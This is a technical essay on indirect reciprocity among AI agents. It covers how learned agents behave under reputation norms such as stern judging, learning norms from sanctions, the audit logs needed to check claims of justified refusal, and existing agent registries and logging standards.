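These gaps probably exaggerate the advantage. In every row except the second, the baselines had only 15 rounds of training and three runs each. High scores also don't show that the agent learned to refuse cheats. Against simple standing, its best response was to help everyone, because nearly everyone it met was good. The same was true in larger populations that used stern judging, where it earned 93% to 95%.

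A better test starts the agents with random reputations under stern judging, so that the learner often meets bad recipients. When it could use the others' exact rules, it learned to help good recipients and refuse bad ones in all five runs, and earned 72% of the full-cooperation payoff. When it had to model the others from observation, it succeeded in only one run in three at first, because its models were based on too few encounters outside its usual behavior. After 100 practice games with random actions, it succeeded in seven runs out of ten, and in those it earned about 94% as much as with the exact rules. In the other three, it settled on a constant action.

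The paper's headline result, 99% of the full-cooperation payoff, comes from a different population. There, the learner faced two other agents. One always refused to help, and the other, designed for the experiment, helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. Both agents rated donors by simple standing, but neither followed that norm's action rule. The learner discriminated in all 20 runs, while the baselines always gave the same amount and earned 69% to 80% of the full-cooperation payoff. LR2, another baseline here, also settled on constant behavior.

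Agents in most of these tests could meet the same partner repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may have helped. When each pair met only once in each role per game, the payoff against simple standing fell from 91% to 70%, while the payoff against stern judging stayed at 73%.

An agent's best response to others that follow a reputation rule can include cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents using stern judging, a learner scored 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a helper. It averaged 3.62 by occasionally refusing to help partners in good standing before its own rating fell, so it must have exploited a helper in at least 31% of rounds. Stern judging is stable when a single unjustified refusal gives an agent a bad reputation, but a learner can gain by cheating when reputations change slowly.

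All these results concern a single agent learning in a population whose behavior is fixed. They show that an agent can learn to act under an existing norm when reputations are public, but not that a norm would emerge if all agents learned at once, or survive if the others responded to being exploited.

### Learning from sanctions

Agents might also learn a norm by observing what others punish. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), learners could give up reward to punish either their own partners or agents that had dealt with someone else, and they could punish cooperators as well as defectors. Punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, especially when agents also had reputations and could choose partners. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation but lower total rewards, so a designer who measured only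 cooperation would choose the system that earned its agents less reward.

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues took a more direct approach in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023). According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, their agents use public sanctions as a shared signal to train classifiers, programs that sort behavior into categories such as acceptable and forbidden. A classifier could give an agent feedback long before the agent's reputation affects its payoff, and could also learn from what happens to other agents.

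To recognise a justified refusal, the classifier would need the recipient's reputation as well as the action, as observers do under a second-order rule. It would also need to recognise sanctions. In the plain donation game, the only sanction is another refusal, so an agent would have to know which refusals were punishments before it could learn from them. Costly punishment or an explicit public mark avoids this circularity. But the classifier can learn only what the population punishes, so if agents punish the highest contributors, as some of Teo's language models did, it will learn that contributing is forbidden.

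## What an agent system must record to check a claim of punishment

In the models, observers know what the donor did, to whom, and what label the recipient had. In a working system, someone has to log these facts. If agent C claims it was punishing A, observers can check that claim only against what was logged.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim must specify, before anyone looks at the evidence, a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's main example is a firm's statement that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. C can state its claim in the same form, saying that its refusal of A at 10:05 was justified under version 2 of stern judging, according to the request log and the history of A's label.

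### A procedure for the observer

Agent D could check that claim in six steps:

1. Confirm that A asked C for help and that C received the request.
2. Find out whether C declined or tried to help and failed.
3. Look up the label that A had when C decided.
4. If the norm is third-order, look up C's own label just before the decision.
5. Apply the assessment rule, then log the verdict, the time and the entries used.
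6. If a required entry is missing, leave C's label as it was and note what was missing.

The last step follows Zhao, who calls a claim undecidable when a required record is missing. Kim and Murase's result on unseen actions implies that leaving the label unchanged does little harm to cooperation if agents stay long enough.

| What the log holds | Example | Rules that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The request and C's response | A asked at 10:05 and C declined | All |
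| A's identity and its label when C decided | A, bad since 10:00 | All except image scoring |
| C's own label beforehand | Good | Third-order rules, such as L1, L2 and L7 |
| The label that C could see | Bad | Rules that judge from the donor's point of view |
| Who reported the response | The message gateway | All |
| The assessment rule and its version | Stern judging, version 2 | All |

Kim and Murase can leave out the fourth row because in their model the donor and the observers either all find the same label or all find none. Real agents may query the record at different times or have different access to it.

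C should not be the only agent that logs requests. If C refused B for no good reason and left B's request out of its log, the log would look the same as if B had never asked. Zhao proves that no sound rule can confirm a claim from records that would look the same if the claim were false. One refusal of a good recipient refutes the claim that C refuses only bad agents, but confirming the claim requires a complete list of requests.

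Digital signatures protect only the entries that exist, so they do not solve this problem. Zhao cites an experiment with a hash chain, which links log entries so that later edits become visible. The hash chain caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications when an agent's own software kept the log, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

The recipient's report is a poor substitute for an outside log. Zhu and colleagues and *The Reciprocity Gradient* both describe systems in which the recipient reports what the donor did. When C refuses A in such a system, the only report comes from A, the known cheat. The operator of a gateway that every request must pass through has less reason to lie, provided the operator owns neither agent.

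### When the recipient's label changes later

Suppose A refuses to help B at 10:00 and is labeled bad. C refuses to help A at 10:05. At 10:10 A helps E and is labeled good again, and at 10:15 D reviews C's refusal. If D looks up A's current label, it will wrongly conclude that C refused a good agent. Conversely, if C refuses A while A is labeled good and A cheats someone before D's review, C's unjustified refusal will look justified.

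These mistakes would be common. In the earlier example with 2% errors, an agent under stern judging or simple standing has a 96% chance of a good label after its next turn as donor, whatever its label was before. If D always reviewed refusals after the recipient's next turn as donor and used current labels, almost every recipient would look good. D would then condemn nearly every justified refusal, so the system would in effect be using image scoring.

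A system can fix this by keeping a dated history of every label. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes something similar for agents' permissions. Each change produces an entry with the old state, the new state, the cause, the responsible party and the time. An auditor can replay the entries to see what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The same format would work for reputations.

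A correction should record both when it takes effect and when it was made. Suppose the system discovers at 10:30 that B lied and that A had helped B after all. The correction should be marked as applying from 10:00 and made at 10:30, so that D can still see that the record showed A as bad when C refused to help A at 10:05. D should judge C by that label, since C could not have known about the lie. If the system instead recalculated every past verdict, C would be labeled bad, which might change the verdicts on everyone who had helped or refused to help C, and so on through the population.

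### How much a refusal reveals

D can also estimate the probability that a refusal came from a discriminator. Suppose nine donors in ten are discriminators whose attempts to help fail 2% of the time, and the other one in ten always refuses. Suppose also that one recipient in ten is bad and that donors know each recipient's true reputation.

Suppose 1,000 donors, 900 of them discriminators, each meet a bad recipient. They all refuse to help, so the chance that a given refusal came from a discriminator is 900/1,000, or 0.90. If they each meet a good recipient instead, 18 discriminators fail to help and the other 100 donors refuse, so the chance is 18/118, or about 0.15. If D knows nothing about the recipient, the chance is about 0.52.

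Now suppose D's label for the recipient is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 recipients, D marks as bad 90 of the 100 bad ones and 90 of the 900 good ones, so only half of those it considers bad deserve the label. Discriminators refuse all of the deserving half and fail to help 2% of the others, which makes 51% overall. The chance that a refusal of a recipient marked bad came from a discriminator is then

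(0.9 × 0.51) / (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

| What D can look up | Recipient looks bad to D | Recipient looks good to D |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's true reputation | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| A label that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The same faulty label, which the donor also used | 0.90 | 0.15 |

In the last row, discriminators refuse everyone whose label is bad, rightly or wrongly, so the errors no longer mislead D about the donor, although innocent recipients still go without help. Avoiding mistakes about the donor is the main reason to log what the donor could see.

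### What the record cannot show

The figure of 0.90 is also the share of discriminators in the population. D learns nothing about a donor from its refusal of a bad recipient, because both kinds of donor refuse. A free rider that meets a bad recipient is therefore excused just as C is, whatever its motive. Zhao finds a similar limit for audits in general, where even complete records cannot show the intent behind an action.

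The calculation supports leaving a donor's label unchanged after a justified refusal, as L7 does, rather than changing a bad donor's label to good, as simple standing and stern judging do.

How the donor treats good recipients is much better evidence. In this population, one act of help rules out an agent that always refuses, and two refusals of good recipients reduce the chance that the donor is a discriminator to about 0.4%. A free rider has one chance in a thousand of meeting three bad recipients in a row, but it could improve those odds by blocking requests from good agents, so the log should include requests that an agent ignored or blocked.

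Designers could add four further safeguards, which the standard models leave out.

**Stated reasons.** When C refuses, it could log its reason with a pointer to the entry that caused A to be labeled bad. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues for producing evidence at the moment of decision, not afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log agents' reasoning, including plans the agents rejected. A dated entry shows that C had its reason when it refused, but a free rider could also log a reason in time by checking every label for an excuse.

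C could publish in advance which agents it will refuse to help and what they must do to regain its help. A free rider could publish the same policy, but D could then check whether the free rider helps everyone entitled to help under it, and the free rider would have to stop free riding to pass.

**Proportionate sanctions.** C could refuse A once, which denies A the 5 that B lost, and then help again if A makes amends. A free rider would prefer to keep refusing, so C's stopping is weak evidence of good faith. Limiting the sanction also reduces the harm if A's label was wrong.

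On appeal, A could show that its label was a mistake, and C could show which label it saw. Appeals require a judge whose rulings other agents accept, and a successful appeal does not restore help an agent has already missed.

### Reputation registries in use

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. The first two began operating in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains by mid-May. On each blockchain, at most 15% of the agents had both a valid registration file and a working service.

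The first proposal for Ethereum's *ERC-8004* let a client rate an agent once the agent had accepted its task. A later version kept this rule and had the agent sign a permission when it accepted. In the donation game, the agent is the donor and the client is the recipient. Under both versions, if donor A refused recipient B, A had not accepted a task, so B could not report the refusal, and a cheat could have turned down requests without leaving a record.

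In the deployed version, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without proof that the two ever dealt with each other. B can now report A's refusal, but anyone can also report a refusal that never happened. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. They also found signs that most reviewers were coordinated fake identities.

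A second-order rule also needs the client's reputation at the time of the refusal. The blockchain keeps entries in order and flags withdrawn feedback without deleting it, so D could reconstruct what others had reported about A at any past moment. But clients do not have to register, so some have no reputation. The registry also has no standard formula for a score, so readers choose whose feedback to count and in which categories. Within one category, some reviewers give yes-or-no answers while others give ratings. Two observers can therefore read the same ledger and disagree about A's reputation, which is enough to undermine stern judging.

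Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, and anyone can respond to it, but nobody rules on disputes. In a developers' forum thread on *ERC-8004*, one team describes a procedure that tests a disputed computation and writes the result to the registries. The procedure could establish whether A's calculation was correct, but not whether C was entitled to refuse A.

The identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays with the token, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that another agent earned. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also link the operator, the software version and the permitted tasks. D could then at least see that a different program is now using a familiar name.

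### Identifiers and activity logs

Proposed activity logs come closer to what D needs, although they were designed for security rather than reputation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry with the calling agent, the agent it called, the time and one of three outcomes: completed, failed or rejected. "Failed" means an execution error, and "rejected" means a refusal. However, a cheat could report its refusals as failures. Records of retries and fallbacks would help D tell whether an agent had really tried, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that current logs rarely include them.

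The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a more formal scheme. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft adopted by one of its working groups, requires each log entry to identify the agent that asked for access, what it asked for, the decision, the time and any risk rating that influenced the decision. If C controls the resource and A asks to use it, an entry could show that C refused because A's rating was bad. That is almost exactly a record of a justified refusal. But each operator decides what the ratings mean, and the draft doesn't require an outside party to keep the log.

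Kühlewind and Birkholz make independent logging part of their main design. Their action records cover events when they take effect, so they might omit a refusal, because nothing happens. A separate type of record covers conversations, including refusals and exchanges between agents. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service declines to record what happened on its side, so C could still refuse B and not record it. They designed the records for checks after the fact and leave live use out of scope, but donors need a current label before each decision.

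| What D needs | ERC-8004, as deployed | IETF draft | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the refusal | Only if someone reports it | Yes, as a denied request | Yes, as part of a conversation |
| The recipient's identity | The client's address | Yes | Yes |
| The recipient's label at the time | D can reconstruct the feedback, but not an agreed label | Possibly, as a risk rating | No, only its permissions |
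| The label the donor saw | No | Possibly, as the same rating | No |
| A writer independent of the donor | Not assured | Not required | Yes, in the main design |

The law will not fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), companies that deploy such systems must keep the logs they control, so three different companies could hold the evidence about A, B and C.

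### Central records, privacy and power

A central record would bring that evidence together and prevent disagreements about labels, but it would also give its operator unusual power. Under stern judging, the operator could isolate a rival by changing one entry, because any agent that helped the rival would be labeled bad too. Simple standing limits this power because agents can help a bad agent without being labeled bad themselves.

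Privacy is harder to protect in linked records than in an ordinary log. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that linked records can reveal which services an agent uses, who took part in a job and roughly how large it was. Even an entry with encrypted contents shows when an interaction took place. One of their remedies is to give an agent a different identifier for each service. But indirect reciprocity needs some identifier that follows A from one partner to the next, because C can punish A for refusing B only if C can tell that the agent asking for help is the one that refused B.

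*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this conflict between keeping complete logs and collecting little data, and lists selective encryption, restricted access and limited storage time among the remedies. A reputation system could publish only pseudonyms, labels and the times at which labels changed. It could encrypt the requests and reasons, decrypt them only on appeal, and delete them after the appeal deadline. Later judgments would still work because they use A's label at the time, not the history behind it.

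Recording only each agent's own conduct would reveal even less. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) proposes counting how often an agent has refused to cooperate. An agent is good until its count reaches a fixed limit, and two agents cooperate only if both are good. This works without recording whom C refused, but C moves closer to the limit whenever it punishes someone.

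Clark and colleagues prove that such a count works only if refusing is much more valuable against a partner who refuses than against one who cooperates. Let g be the gain from refusing a cooperator and l the loss avoided by refusing a defector, both as a share of the gain from mutual cooperation. The condition is g < l/(1 + l). When two agents play the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, both are 0.25, but g would have to be below 0.2. The condition also fails for every other b and c, so agents that trade help in this way cannot rely on the count. It suits joint work in which an agent loses a lot by contributing alone.

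Designers can also divide control of the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a system that anchors logs to a shared ledger, so that no single party holds them. This makes it harder to alter entries secretly, but someone must still decide which assessment rule turns entries into labels. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) avoids a central score. Agents vouch for one another at four levels of trust, and each agent follows chains of these endorsements from those it already trusts. No operator can blacklist A for everyone, but C and D may reach different opinions of A because they start from different contacts. Such a system would need an assessment rule that tolerates disagreement, such as simple standing with a shared log of actions.
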